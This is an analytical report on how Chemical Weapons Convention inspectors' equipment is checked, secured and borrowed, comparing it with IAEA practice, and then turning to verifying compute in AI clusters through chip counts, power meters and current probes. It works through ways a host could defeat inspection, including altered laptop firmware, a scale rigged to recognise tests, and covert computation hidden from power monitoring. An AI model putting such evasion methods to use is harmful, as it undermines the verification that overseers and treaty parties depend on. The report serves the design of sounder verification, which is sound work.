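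The six-day figure makes sense for a short visit. A Schedule 2 inspection, including the preliminary report, normally takes no more than 120 hours, so a host that broke a seal on the first night would run out of time to repair it. (The text doesn't specify whether several people could share the work and finish sooner.) But six days gives little assurance for equipment left in a computing centre for months between visits, because the host would have time to repair a broken seal before the inspectors returned. The list requires long-term seals to be "highly resistant to tampering" but doesn't set a longer time for them.

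Sampling kits also come pre-cleaned and sealed. They should include enough spare parts for the host to test some of them for contamination. These measures protect an honest host from a false accusation caused by a dirty bottle, and make it harder for a cheating host to blame a positive result on contamination.

Apart from the seals, the inspectors' protections are mostly worded more loosely than the host's. Under Annex 2, security against tampering "should be incorporated when applicable". For the GC-MS, a way to prevent and detect unauthorised changes to components or software is only "advisable", whereas the ban on hidden storage is absolute. The drafters may have thought firmer wording was unnecessary because the Secretariat keeps custody of the equipment, but that reason would not apply to equipment that stays with the host.

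The infrared spectrometer's specification has the opposite problem, because it requires more than any software can guarantee. The software must "exclude the possibility of the device being tampered with" and indicate all tampering, but someone who replaces the program can also replace its alarm. The same paragraph calls for periodic checks of the device's "meteorological characteristics", presumably a slip for "metrological", which means related to measurement.

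### Comparing a copy with the original

The hardware and software of both the laptop and the GC-MS should be easy to compare with verified originals. The host can then look for anything that the Secretariat or a supplier has added, and the inspectors can look for changes by the host. A match is evidence that the item is a faithful copy, but not that the original is harmless or measures correctly, because a faithful copy would include any hidden function that the original had.

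Much therefore depends on who has verified the original. For the GC-MS, each program for a particular kind of inspection receives "independent certification from the Secretariat". "Independent" is an odd word here, since the Secretariat also chooses the instrument, buys it and sends it out with its own staff. Member states may inspect any additional measures that the Secretariat uses to limit what the instrument can do. Suppliers must also give the Secretariat a report on how well their equipment performs. A supplier's tests may well show that an instrument detects what it should, but they are unlikely to check for hidden functions.

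Some governments have to trust a rival's software when inspectors use AMDIS. A US government laboratory developed the program with support from the Defense Department, according to NIST's *AMDIS* page, and the OPCW uses it to protect the secrets of companies in Russia, China and Iran as well as the West. NIST offers it free to any chemist, so a suspicious state can run it on its own samples and check whether it reveals anything it should suppress. This is a useful test of ordinary behaviour, but it would probably miss a function that stayed dormant until it received an unusual input.

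The laptop is harder to verify. It must run Windows and Microsoft Office, which together contain tens of millions of lines of code that neither the Secretariat nor most hosts have read. Someone also has to run the comparison on a computer that both sides trust, because a doctored laptop could falsely show that its own files match. Officials can take out the removable drive and read it on another machine. But this doesn't check the laptop's firmware (the built-in software that starts it up and runs its components), which is stored on chips that stay in the laptop, or any flaws in the chips themselves.

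## The host's check of the equipment on arrival and departure

Officials who meet an inspection team at an airport only have to establish that a laptop is the right one, not prove that its firmware is trustworthy. Paragraph 29 gives them the right to check and exclude items, subject to the inspection's deadlines. Each item must match, to the host's satisfaction, the description of the equipment approved "for the particular type of inspection", and must carry the Secretariat's authentication documents and devices (tags and seals).

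The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* calls this a "limited right to inspect and exclude equipment". American officials expected a further document to settle how long the check could take and how intrusive it could be. The Conference adopted that document, the OPCW's *Procedures for the Inspection of Equipment* (1997), on 14 May 1997, nine days before it adopted the first equipment list. Its three pages of rules settle a good deal about how intrusive the check can be, but very little about how long it can take.

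### What officials may do to an item

The papers should describe the item, its technical specifications and operational requirements, and how the Secretariat designated, calibrated and approved it. This last part is useful because the host may repeat the Secretariat's methods. If the Secretariat calibrated a spectrometer with a known chemical, for example, host officials could ask to see the instrument identify that chemical again.

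Officials may examine every item. They can check its papers, look it over and carry out "other non-destructive tests", on software as well as hardware. But they may not disable it, interfere with how it works or alter any stored data that it needs to work properly.

The procedures don't mention opening a case or plugging in a cable. Either could be harmless, or could leave the inspectors unable to trust the item again. If the team leader thinks a test might damage something, he or she must tell the host's representative, who must take the leader's suggestions into account. The procedures don't give either of them the final decision. If the host went ahead and broke an instrument, it would violate the rules, but the team would still be unable to use the instrument.

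The check is one of the few times when host officials have a legitimate reason to handle the inspectors' equipment, which gives them an opportunity to tamper with it. Inspectors must therefore be present throughout and "observe fully". The procedures don't limit how many items officials may examine at once, and a team of two would struggle to watch everything if the host opened ten bags on five tables. The inspectors also may not cause unnecessary delay.

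### Exclusion and retention

A host can't exclude an item for being too capable, though it may refuse one that the Secretariat didn't let it examine beforehand. But the host itself must be satisfied that the item fits the description, and the procedures provide no way to appeal its decision at the airport.

An excluded item stays at the point of entry under joint control or joint seal until the team collects it on the way home. The host therefore can't use exclusion to gain unsupervised access to a laptop. However, the host can still leave the team without the laptop, and there may be no time to send another from The Hague.

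The inspection report must record every exclusion and the host's reasons for it, so even a thin pretext for excluding an instrument would be on file in The Hague. The report must also mention any discussion about how to inspect the equipment and any other incident during the check. The treaty separately requires the report to describe how the host cooperated.

Paragraph 29 covers equipment "brought in or removed", and the 1997 procedures also apply at the point of exit. Checking the identity of each item again on departure shows whether the team is leaving with what it brought. An operator with secrets should probably worry more about a missing item than an extra one, because a device left behind could keep collecting information.

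The procedures also cover misuse of equipment by inspectors. If the host demonstrates after the inspection that someone modified an item or used it for something other than the inspection's needs, the host's representative and the team leader try to resolve the matter. If they can't, the item stays at the point of exit under joint control or seal until the two sides settle the question in the presence of a Secretariat representative. This is presumably someone sent from The Hague, since the team leader already works for the Secretariat.

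"Demonstrated" is a higher standard than the "satisfaction" that applies on arrival, so a host can keep an item out of the country more easily than it can stop one from leaving. Keeping the device also protects a secret only if the device hasn't already transmitted it. If the host complains that inspectors have abused their privileges, it consults the Director-General about whether they did and how to prevent a repetition. The treaty's paragraph on such abuse doesn't mention compensation.

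### Inviolability and the twelve-hour limit

The host's right to inspect equipment is in tension with the equipment's inviolability. Paragraph 11(d) of Part II, in the OPCW text of the treaty, makes approved equipment inviolable "subject to provisions contained in this Convention", one of which is paragraph 29. The 1997 procedures allow the check "without prejudice to" paragraph 11(d), so each text is subject to the other. The sensible reading is that officials may handle an item only as much as they need to identify it.

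Member states that the team passes through must also respect the equipment's inviolability, and paragraph 29 gives them no right to inspect it. Customs officers at a connecting airport therefore shouldn't open the bags, which removes one opportunity for tampering.

In a challenge inspection, the accusing state may send an observer with the team if the host agrees, but the observer's samples and equipment, unlike the team's, are not inviolable. The US government says this is to prevent observers from using their immunity to carry unauthorised items in or out.

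A separate clause covers inspectors' personal belongings and exempts them from customs duty unless the law bans or controls their import. The 1997 procedures don't mention these belongings. An inspector's phone may well have a better camera and more storage than anything in the sealed bags, so the operator of an AI cluster would want a rule for phones and watches as well as instruments.

The procedures set no fixed time limit for the check, but it must leave both sides enough time to meet the treaty's deadlines. The most pressing deadline gives the host 12 hours to help the team reach the site. American officials read this as a duty to help, not a guarantee that the team will arrive in time, so a late arrival wouldn't necessarily put the host in breach. A slow check gives the site longer to prepare, but it doesn't shorten a routine inspection, because the time allowed for one starts when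 the team arrives at the site.

How much of the 12 hours is left for equipment depends on how far the plant is from the point of entry. Britain normally uses the closest of six airports, while India brings every team in through Delhi. The official US point of entry is Washington Dulles, but the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) reports that inspectors also used Atlanta, Detroit and Dallas during the pandemic.

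In a challenge inspection, the host has 36 hours to get the team to the site, and the two sides may spend up to 72 hours from the team's arrival negotiating the perimeter, according to the OPCW's *Three Types of Inspections*. Officials could therefore have much longer to look at the equipment than in a routine inspection, even though relations are likely to be worst in a challenge inspection. Under the 1997 procedures, an item that passes the check in a routine inspection may go to the site without restriction, but in a challenge inspection the host can negotiate limits on its use.

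### One laptop, from landing to departure

India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention trains escort officers with a manual, *Chemical Industry Inspections*, that includes a sample notification for an invented inspection. In the sample, four inspectors arrive with about 150 kilograms of equipment, which fills about a cubic metre. The notification does not list the items.

The treaty doesn't require the notification to include an equipment list, although India's guidance says it will. In the sample papers, the list comes with the inspection mandate, which the team leader hands over on arrival. Some officials may therefore not know which instruments the team is bringing until it arrives.

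The team should reach the plant by 00:45. Suppose that the drive takes five hours, that passports and the mandate take one, and that the bags hold 40 items. One official working through them in turn would have at most nine minutes for each. For a laptop, the check might go like this:

1. The official confirms that the seal on the bag is intact. With an inspector watching, the official breaks the seal, takes out the laptop and compares its serial number with the one that the Secretariat supplied.

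2. The official looks for the laptop on two lists: the Conference's list of approved types, where it comes under "computer (notebook/printer)", and the list that came with the mandate. An item could be of an approved type and still be missing from the second list.

3. The official reads the laptop's papers and compares the description with the machine, including its model, screen and ports.

4. An inspector starts the laptop, and the official compares its programs with those of a verified original. Starting Windows changes files on the disk, but the ban on altering data covers only what the laptop needs in order to work properly, so an ordinary start-up is probably acceptable. The official could also ask to copy the removable drive, but would need the inspectors to unlock it.

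5. The inspectors put the laptop back in its bag and apply a new seal for the journey to the plant.

A strict official might stop at step 3, because the Secretariat's Lenovo ThinkPad has a small screen and no VGA port and so doesn't fit the 2010 list. The laptop would presumably match the Secretariat's own papers, and an official who relied on those would let it through. But the 1997 procedures define approved equipment as equipment from the Conference's list, so an official who checked against that list could reasonably argue for excluding it.

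The Secretariat interprets old specifications loosely, which saves everyone trouble while relations are good. But an uncooperative host could use this as an excuse to take away the team's computer, and the AirTag would be an even better excuse.

When the work is over, the laptop goes through a shorter version of the same check. In Britain, officials first check that the hard drive has been erased. Erasing it could destroy the evidence if a program on the laptop had collected more than it should. To show misuse, the host would need to examine the drive before the erasure, but the treaty makes the inspectors' records inviolable. The host is entitled to copies of the information gathered about its site and receives a list of the material the team is taking away, but neither would reveal files that the inspectors didn't know they had.

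### How four countries do it

In Britain, the escort team is usually two officials and one technical adviser from Porton Down, the government's chemical defence laboratory. According to the UK government handbook, the adviser goes through the equipment with a member of the inspection team and compares it with the mandate and the approved lists. This pairing makes it easy for the inspectors to watch the check. Officials "may" apply new seals before the onward journey, so resealing is apparently not automatic.

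Britain has a separate arrangement for inspections that include chemical sampling. The OPCW sends all the equipment directly to the plant, and officials check it there instead of at the airport. The team is likely to bring its most capable instrument, the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, to these inspections. Checking it at the plant departs from the letter of paragraph 29, which refers to the point of entry, but it avoids unpacking a delicate instrument twice. It also means that a dispute over the instrument would begin on the company's premises, with the inspectors ready to start work.

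India's manual contains the most specific instructions, in an appendix labelled as an OPCW document. Officials should verify the seal on each container, match serial numbers with the Secretariat's information, and keep any excluded item in their own custody under joint seal and lock. The manual's checklist for escort officers has one line for the equipment check on arrival and another for the check on departure. Indian officials get regular practice. *Verification*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, counts 383 industry inspections by June 2024, including 22 in 2023.

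Australia has had 66 routine inspections since 1997, four of them in the latest reporting year, according to *Output 1.5* by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), the country's National Authority. ASNO's *The inspection process* says that ASNO officers accompany inspectors at all times, but ASNO seems to have published little about how they check equipment. The *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* includes the whole convention as a schedule, so paragraph 29, the legal basis for the check, is part of an Australian statute.

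The United States has gone furthest in checking inspection equipment. Its Technical Equipment Inspection programme analysed proposed equipment for several years before the treaty came into force. *Technical Equipment Inspection (TEI) During Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Baseline* recounts that in June, as inspections began at American military sites, the programme's staff travelled to the OPCW's equipment warehouse in The Hague. They evaluated the equipment for safety, environmental effects and "technical security", and certified part of it for use at American facilities. When each inspection team landed, officials checked that its equipment was consistent with what their colleagues had seen in The Hague.

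Under this arrangement, the difficult examination happens where there is time for it, and only a comparison remains to be done at the airport, which is what paragraph 29 was written for. But the treaty doesn't mention national certification, so the United States would still have to admit an item of an approved type with the right papers if the programme hadn't certified it, unless the Secretariat had denied the Americans access to it.

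For inspections of American industry, the Commerce Department leads the host team, while DTRA processes the inspectors' equipment at the point of entry. A company may never see this. The *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes for companies, describes the inspection in some detail but doesn't mention the equipment check.

None of these national documents describes a host excluding an item or a dispute over one. This is only weak evidence that exclusions are rare, because an exclusion would be recorded in the inspection report, which the treaty keeps confidential, and a handbook for companies or escort officers would be unlikely to discuss a dispute at an airport. Outsiders can expect to learn little more than ASNO's remark that its four inspections "proceeded smoothly".

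### An altered laptop that would pass

The procedures are well suited to catching the wrong item. An attentive official with the lists and papers would probably notice an unlisted camera or a laptop with a different serial number. The official would probably also notice if someone had opened a bag on the way, as long as its seal was good.

The host's checks are poorly suited to finding a hidden function in an approved item. Suppose someone altered the ThinkPad's firmware before the Secretariat packed it, so that the laptop copied every document into spare memory on one of its circuit boards. The seal on the bag would still be intact, and the serial number and the programs on the drive would match. The laptop would start normally, and running the Secretariat's tests again would produce the same results. Erasing the drive at the end of the inspection would not remove the copied documents from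 the spare memory.

To find the alteration, officials would probably have to open the case, read the firmware directly from its chip and compare it with a trustworthy copy. The procedures don't clearly forbid this. But it would take specialist equipment and much longer than nine minutes, and the team leader could reasonably object that the laptop was no longer fit for use after the host had probed its chips. More time would help only to a limited extent, because a hidden function could stay dormant through every test.

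The host therefore relies mostly on what happened before the team landed. American officials read paragraph 28 as giving the Secretariat sole control of approved equipment, but that control begins only when the Secretariat buys an item. It also doesn't protect the host from tampering by someone inside the Secretariat, or by an intruder in the computers that staff use to prepare the laptops. Such an intruder could change the verified original, and every altered laptop would then match it. This is plausible, because the OPCW recently blocked an advanced malware campaign.

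The American approach reduces this dependence, because specialists who examine equipment in The Hague have time for tests that nobody could run at an airport. In practice, not every state can do this, since many National Authorities probably have no such specialists. An item can also change between the examination and the inspection. In June 2023, DTRA and the OPCW signed a collaboration arrangement that includes "equipment validation" (OPCW, 2023). If this covers inspection instruments, DTRA, which processes inspectors' equipment on arrival in the United States, is also helping to decide whether that equipment is fit for use elsewhere. This may well produce better instruments, but a government that distrusts the United States could reasonably want to do its own tests.

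An AI cluster's operator could copy the American method by examining a measuring device at length beforehand, then comparing the delivered device with it on arrival. The operator would have to compare the code on every chip that can store code, because a matching serial number and an unbroken seal show only that the device is the one the inspectors packed.

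## Limits on use at the site, and equipment lent by the host

An instrument that passes the check at the airport can go to the plant, but the host may still restrict where and how inspectors use it. Annex 1 of the OPCW's 2010 list gives two grounds for this, confidentiality and safety. The OPCW and the host state can write such restrictions into a facility agreement, which is their standing arrangement for inspections of one particular site.

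### Confidentiality and safety

The confidentiality ground comes from the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, which lets states protect their secrets as they "deem necessary", provided they still demonstrate compliance. If a company makes a Schedule 2 chemical in one reactor and tests a secret, unrelated process in the next one, the host could ban cameras from the hall, or allow photographs only from an angle that leaves out the second reactor.

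Inspectors don't usually take photographs themselves. Under the OPCW text of the treaty, they ask for a photograph, a representative of the host or the site takes it, and they can have it taken again if they decide it doesn't show what they asked for. For former weapons factories, the OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Production Facilities* (1999) adds that the inspectors supply the camera, which takes two identical photographs in a row so that each side can keep one. The host therefore controls what is in the frame, and the inspectors don't have to rely on the host's camera.

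The safety ground covers equipment that could hurt someone or start a fire. In a building with solvent vapour in the air, a spark from a camera flash might ignite the vapour. The 2010 list requires electronics for such places to be "intrinsically safe", meaning they can't release enough energy to do this. But the specification for digital cameras requires a flash and doesn't mention explosive atmospheres, and the Secretariat has bought ordinary consumer models, so a careful site manager would probably refuse to let one into such a building.

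When a safety rule bars an item, the inspectors and the host should agree on another procedure that still achieves the inspection's goals. If the item is a camera, under the 1999 model agreement the host supplies a safe one if it can. If no camera is safe in that area, the host must explain why in writing and propose an alternative. The explanation goes into the inspection report with the team leader's comments. For other instruments, the alternative might be to analyse a sample outside the hazardous area, or to watch site staff measure a tank's level by hand.

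Annex 1 mentions an alternative procedure only in connection with safety, so it doesn't require a host that bars an instrument to protect a secret to offer a substitute. The host still has to satisfy the inspectors. The UK government tells companies that protecting confidential information does not release them from showing that their work is lawful. A British company that denies inspectors sufficient access can be prosecuted, and the country's inspection report may include an "uncertainty".

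The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 2 Plant Sites* (1998) treats safety and confidentiality more equally as grounds for restricting equipment. It contains a blank table for restrictions on approved equipment, with columns for the item, the restriction, the reason (such as safety or confidentiality) and an alternative if the inspectors require one. Both sides must agree to any change in the table.

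The 1999 agreement gives the host more freedom, because the host updates the list of safety restrictions itself. This is reasonable, since the site's engineers know its hazards best, but a cheating host could invent a hazard to keep an instrument away from something. The inspectors' main protection is that the host must explain each refusal and provide another way to do the work, and that the refusal goes on record. The Schedule 2 agreement is weaker because it says the host "may" explain a safety refusal, although it "shall" provide an alternative. The US government's copy of the model for Schedule 1 facilities has the same wording.

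The operator of an AI cluster could make similar claims, for example that a probe on a power cable or network link could crash a training run that had cost millions of dollars. Inspectors would find this hard to judge.

### Asking for the host's equipment

Under paragraph 30, inspectors may ask to use equipment that is already on the site, but the host has only a weak duty to agree. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the host may refuse if, for example, a private company doesn't want its equipment used. Inspectors have a stronger position at weapons destruction plants, where the treaty gives them a right to use the instruments with which the host monitors the destruction.

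Lending equipment helps a host protect its secrets. The instrument brings nothing new into the site and stays there afterwards with everything in its memory, so the host can trust it almost completely from the start. Inspectors will find it much harder to trust the instrument, because the host has had sole control of it, possibly for years.

The two model agreements describe how a loan should work. At a Schedule 2 site, the host lists the items it is willing to lend, along with any conditions and costs. An inspector requests an item in writing and signs for it. Before using it, the team may confirm that it performs like the OPCW's own equipment of that kind or, if the OPCW has none, that it suits the purpose. The 1999 agreement also allows the host's staff to operate the equipment while inspectors supervise.

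These are blank templates, so they don't show how often inspectors borrow anything. The loans in the British handbook are mundane: a telephone line, a fax line, a shredder and any special protective clothing. A team that brings its own spectrometer for chemical analysis still needs about 20 square metres of laboratory with power, water and preferably a fume cupboard. The treaty also lets inspectors ask the host to carry out the analysis in their presence, presumably on the site's own instruments.

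Inspectors may depend on the host's scales without ever borrowing them. The approved list includes portable weighing equipment for loads of up to ten tonnes, but when inspectors work out a mass balance, many of the figures in the company's records probably come from the company's own scales. An inaccurate scale would make those records wrong, and they might still agree with each other.

If the two sides disagree about a measurement, the 1999 agreement requires them to try to settle the disagreement before the inspection ends. If necessary, each side then records its method and result. The host may also certify a reading as accurate as soon as it is taken, which would make it awkward to dispute later.

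### Testing a borrowed scale

Inspectors can test a borrowed instrument in four main ways:

- They can run a blank, which means measuring nothing: an empty platform, or clean solvent in a spectrometer. Any reading other than zero points to contamination or a fault.
- They can measure a reference, an object or sample whose true value they know. This shows whether the instrument reads too high or too low.
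- They can repeat a measurement several times to see how much the readings vary.
- They can measure the same thing with their own device and compare the results.

*Testing the Floor Scale Designated for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's UF6 Cylinder Portal Monitor* (Curtis and Weier, 2009) shows how this works in practice. Curtis and Weier, who worked at an American government laboratory, wanted to know whether a commercial floor scale could replace the hanging load cell (an electronic force sensor) that nuclear inspectors use to weigh cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. A technician from the manufacturer tested the scale with reference weights and found it accurate to within half a kilogram. A few days later, Curtis and Weier made 54 weighings, and the scale read 1 kg too high on average.

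They blamed cold air from an open loading door, which had disturbed the calibration of their test weights, so part of the error may have been in the weights and not in the scale. The error also grew with the load, from about 0.4 kg at 570 kg to 1.3 kg at 2,270 kg, which is a reason to test a scale with something about as heavy as the objects inspectors want to weigh.

Then they put a bag of ice on each corner of the platform, above the sensors. Within about 15 minutes the reading had fallen by more than 7 kg. A cheating host could presumably alter the reading with a hidden heater or cooler, without touching the scale's electronics or software.

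Suppose inspectors borrow a plant's floor scale to check 20 containers of a Schedule 2 chemical. The company has declared that each weighs 1,045 kg when full. The scale's errors are about as large as those Curtis and Weier found.

1. The inspectors run a blank. The empty platform reads zero.
2. They put 1,000 kg of reference weights on the scale ten times. The readings average 1,001.0 kg, with a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 0.4 kg.
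3. They work out how far chance could have shifted that average. The answer is 0.4 ÷ √10, or about 0.13 kg, so an excess of 1 kg is almost certainly a real bias.
4. They weigh the containers and subtract 1 kg from each reading. A container that reads 1,046 kg weighs about 1,045 kg, as declared.

The correction matters more for the total than for any single container. Without it, the bias would add 20 kg over 20 containers, while the random errors partly cancel and contribute only about 0.4 × √20, or 1.8 kg. After the correction, the inspectors are still unsure of the bias by about 0.13 kg per container, or 2.5 kg in all. The two uncertainties combine to √(1.8² + 2.5²), or about 3 kg in a total of nearly 21 tonnes.

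The example assumes that accurate reference weights are available. A team that flies in with 150 kg of luggage can't bring a tonne of metal, so it would probably have to use the host's weights. If the host had altered those weights to match a false scale, the scale would still pass the test.

### A scale that recognises the test

Even with perfect reference weights, the scale could pass every test and still give false readings. Suppose the company has secretly removed 10 kg from each container (200 kg in total) and changed the scale's software to add 10 kg to any load between 1,020 and 1,060 kg.

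| On the scale | True weight | Reading | What the inspectors conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 kg | 0 kg | The blank is fine |
| Reference weights | 1,000 kg | 1,001 kg | The scale reads 1 kg high |
| Reference weights again | 1,000 kg | About 1,001 kg | The scale is consistent |
| A container | 1,035 kg | 1,046 kg | It holds the declared amount |

Weighing the container again would give the same wrong answer. Adding a 5 kg weight wouldn't reveal the error either, because the reading would go up by exactly 5 kg.

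The inspectors could catch this trick by using a reference weight of 1,043 kg instead of a round number. But the company could use a different trigger, such as a hidden switch that an employee presses when the reference weights come out. To rule out such triggers, the inspectors would have to make the test indistinguishable from an ordinary weighing, both to the scale's sensors and to anyone who could send the scale a signal.

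It is safer to compare the scale with the inspectors' own load cell after the scale has given its readings. The inspectors seal the containers as they come off the scale, choose some at random and weigh those on the load cell. The specification for the OPCW's weighing equipment sets an accuracy of 0.1%, which is about 1 kg here, so the load cell would detect a difference of 10 kg. One check is enough if every container is short, but if only four of the 20 are short, checking five at random would miss all four about 28% of the time.

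The inspectors' equipment isn't always better than the host's. The nuclear inspectors' load cell should be accurate to one part in 3,000, but Curtis and Weier report that it rarely achieves this in the field, partly because of rough handling and poor maintenance. It can also weigh only 10 to 15 cylinders an hour. Using the plant's scale for most cylinders and checking a few independently could therefore save a lot of time. This wouldn't work for an instrument with no portable equivalent, such as a traffic counter built into a cluster's network equipment.

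### How nuclear inspectors share instruments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has stricter rules for equipment that it shares with a plant's operator. Its standard agreements require it to make full use of the state's own accounting for nuclear material and to avoid unnecessary duplication. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, add practical reasons for sharing. Modern plants are highly automated and need expensive instruments in the middle of the process, and a shared instrument costs less and exposes fewer people to radiation. (Tolk worked at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, and Zendel at the IAEA.)

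The IAEA is cautious because an operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs, or can see its data, has a better chance of defeating it. The IAEA therefore assumes that its partner might be an adversary with the resources of a state. It assumes that this adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, probably has a copy to practise on, and can make a perfect replacement for a case that it damages while breaking in.

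In 2009 the main safeguards were as follows:

- A deputy director general had to approve each arrangement, after experts had looked for weaknesses in the equipment as the two sides would actually use it.
- The equipment stayed under seal, and the operator could not get to it without the IAEA present, even if it broke down. The IAEA had to approve and install every software update.
- The equipment had to protect its data cryptographically before the operator could alter them. This shows which sensor produced a reading and when, and that nobody has changed it since. Nuclear experts call this "data authentication", which has nothing to do with the authentication documents that the OPCW attaches to its equipment.
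- The operator could not see shared readings until it had declared its own figures.

The last rule exists because every measurement has some error. At one plant that Curtis and Weier describe, a cylinder is suspect if its weight differs from the declared weight by more than 2 kg. If the operator had removed 3 kg and then saw that the scale read 1.5 kg high, it could safely declare the original weight, because the reading would be only 1.5 kg below it. If it had to declare first, it would risk a difference of more than 2 kg.

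Operators find these restrictions frustrating and ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that such trust would often allow operators to alter the equipment or the data. If an operator's instrument doesn't meet the rules, the IAEA can still check whether its readings are consistent with other evidence. It can rely on the readings further only if it can establish in some other way that they are genuine. The OPCW's 1999 model agreement also provides for tamper-proofing the host's monitoring instruments, but leaves the details for each site to fill in.

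Inspectors can also copy the data from an instrument that the operator keeps. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a Sandia device that sits on the cable from the operator's sensor, as close to the sensor as possible. It sends the inspectors a secure, byte-for-byte copy of the data without interfering with the plant, and Sandia has tested it at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel site. The copy doesn't show whether the sensor was right. If ice on the load cells caused a false weight reading, the inspectors would receive the same false reading.

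The operator may not want to share the data at all. Finch and colleagues suggest starting at plants that pack spent fuel for burial, where the weights and movements of the fuel are unlikely to be sensitive. Sharing data is harder at uranium enrichment plants. *Building Confidence in Approaches for Monitoring the Weight of UF6 Cylinders* explains that their operators have to protect data that could help another country make nuclear weapons, while the IAEA needs to know that nobody has tampered with the readings.

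Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Platform Scale Testing Center Fact Sheet* describes a scale with two load cells stacked at each corner, which could let the operator and the IAEA each take their own readings. The same weight presses on both cells, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics. But the IAEA would still get a continuous record of the weight, so stacking the cells helps to assure the inspectors more than it protects the operator's secrets.

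## What inspectors would need to measure in a closed AI cluster

Nuclear inspectors who borrow a scale know they need to measure weight, but no single reading would show whether the owner of an AI cluster is keeping an agreement. An agreement might ban training runs above a certain size, or require safety tests before a company offers a new model to the public, and checking compliance with these rules seems to require quite different instruments.

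Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found that much of the verification problem is the same whatever rule an agreement sets. Inspectors first have to establish how many chips the host has, whether they are running, and whether they did the work the host declares. Only then can anyone test whether that work was allowed. Their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, because smaller violations could be impossible to distinguish from measurement errors.

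| Question | Instrument | What it reveals | What it could leak | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips? | Visual count, seals, cameras | Number and location of chips | Size and layout of the site | Inspectors walk through; cameras stay |
| Are they running? | Electricity meter for a site, rack or server | Power use over time | How busy the site is | A few standard meters, or one for each rack or server |
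| Are they running, and on what? | Current probe on each chip's supply | The pattern of the work | Possibly details of the model's design | Thousands of probes; some servers may need redesigning |
| Is the declared work the work done? | Network tap | Data moving between machines | Potentially everything, including model weights | Someone has to modify or replace network equipment |
| Is there room for undeclared work? | Memory test | Whether the memory holds anything else | Little, if only the inspectors' own data comes back | Interrupts the work and needs a path for sending data in |

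### Counting the chips

Counting the chips needs the least technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which each state declares its data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample is there. Cameras and guarded exits show whether anyone removes chips between visits. START, a nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, is a precedent for the guarded exits. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could start within a year if governments wanted them to.

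Inspectors can check the declared number of chips with a fairly small random sample. If a fraction p of the declared chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of n declared chips includes at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1% missing, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding a missing chip, and this figure is about the same for a cluster of 100,000 chips as for one of 10,000. But the chips are inside servers, so a purely visual count only counts servers. To see the chips, someone has to open the server, which takes it out of service. A seal on a server that inspectors have already opened would save them from opening it again.

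The host reveals the size and layout of its site, which an enemy could use to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that, despite that risk, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The larger weakness is that a count covers only the buildings the host has declared. To deal with hidden buildings, both papers propose tracking chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

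### Metering the power

Electricity use shows whether a chip that inspectors have counted is idle or running at full capacity. Baker and colleagues think a few standard meters might be enough to measure a whole data centre, but inspectors would have to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment. Measuring each chip separately would remove most of the resulting error, but it could mean redesigning servers to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply, with thousands of sensors in a single data centre and millions across the industry. One sensor per rack would be a compromise, with wider margins of error. With any of these methods, inspectors would have to look for power cables and backup generators that bypass the meters.

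Hosts would probably accept a site electricity meter more readily than any other equipment that runs continuously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, describes electricity data as generally less sensitive than other intelligence sources. A meter also does not need a connection to the outside. Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA's practice, in which inspectors read their devices' logs on site under the owner's supervision.

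Inspectors would then compare the running time with the declared work. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours, and the host declares one training run of 10²⁵ operations. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so the inspectors assume that the run achieved 50% of this peak:

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.5) ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours

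That leaves 1.6 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for about 2,300 chips to work all month on something else. But if the host's engineers managed only 40%, the declared run took 6.9 million chip-hours and almost no chip-hours are missing. Since real figures range from below 1% to around 90%, an honest host could easily appear to be hiding work.

It would be better to work out the number of operations from the energy used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, with discouraging results. The most energy-intensive operation they measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mainly because it worked with more precise numbers. The same amount of energy could therefore power very different numbers of operations, depending on their type.

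They calculated that even a perfect power reading could not rule out hidden computation of up to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a coarser format that runs twice as fast. If the declared work takes up 42% of the time, hidden work in the other 58% is worth 116%. This worst case gives the cheater every advantage at once, but a schedule they constructed still hid at least 41%. The limit fell to about 6% when inspectors could re-run the declared work themselves under the strictest conditions. Power readings are therefore good evidence that chips are running, but inspectors also need some way to check the declared work to judge reliably how much the chips compute.

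### Recognising the work by its current

Inspectors could also look at the pattern of power use rather than the total. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector briefly review the host's code and record how much power the chips use while the chips do approved work. After that, the inspector would need only the power readings and would check them for departures from the recording.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this in November with a probe clamped around the supply of one Nvidia H200. A program learned the pattern of current from permitted work alone, which was running a model to answer queries, and idling. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows in which the chip was training a model, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among queries,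 typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

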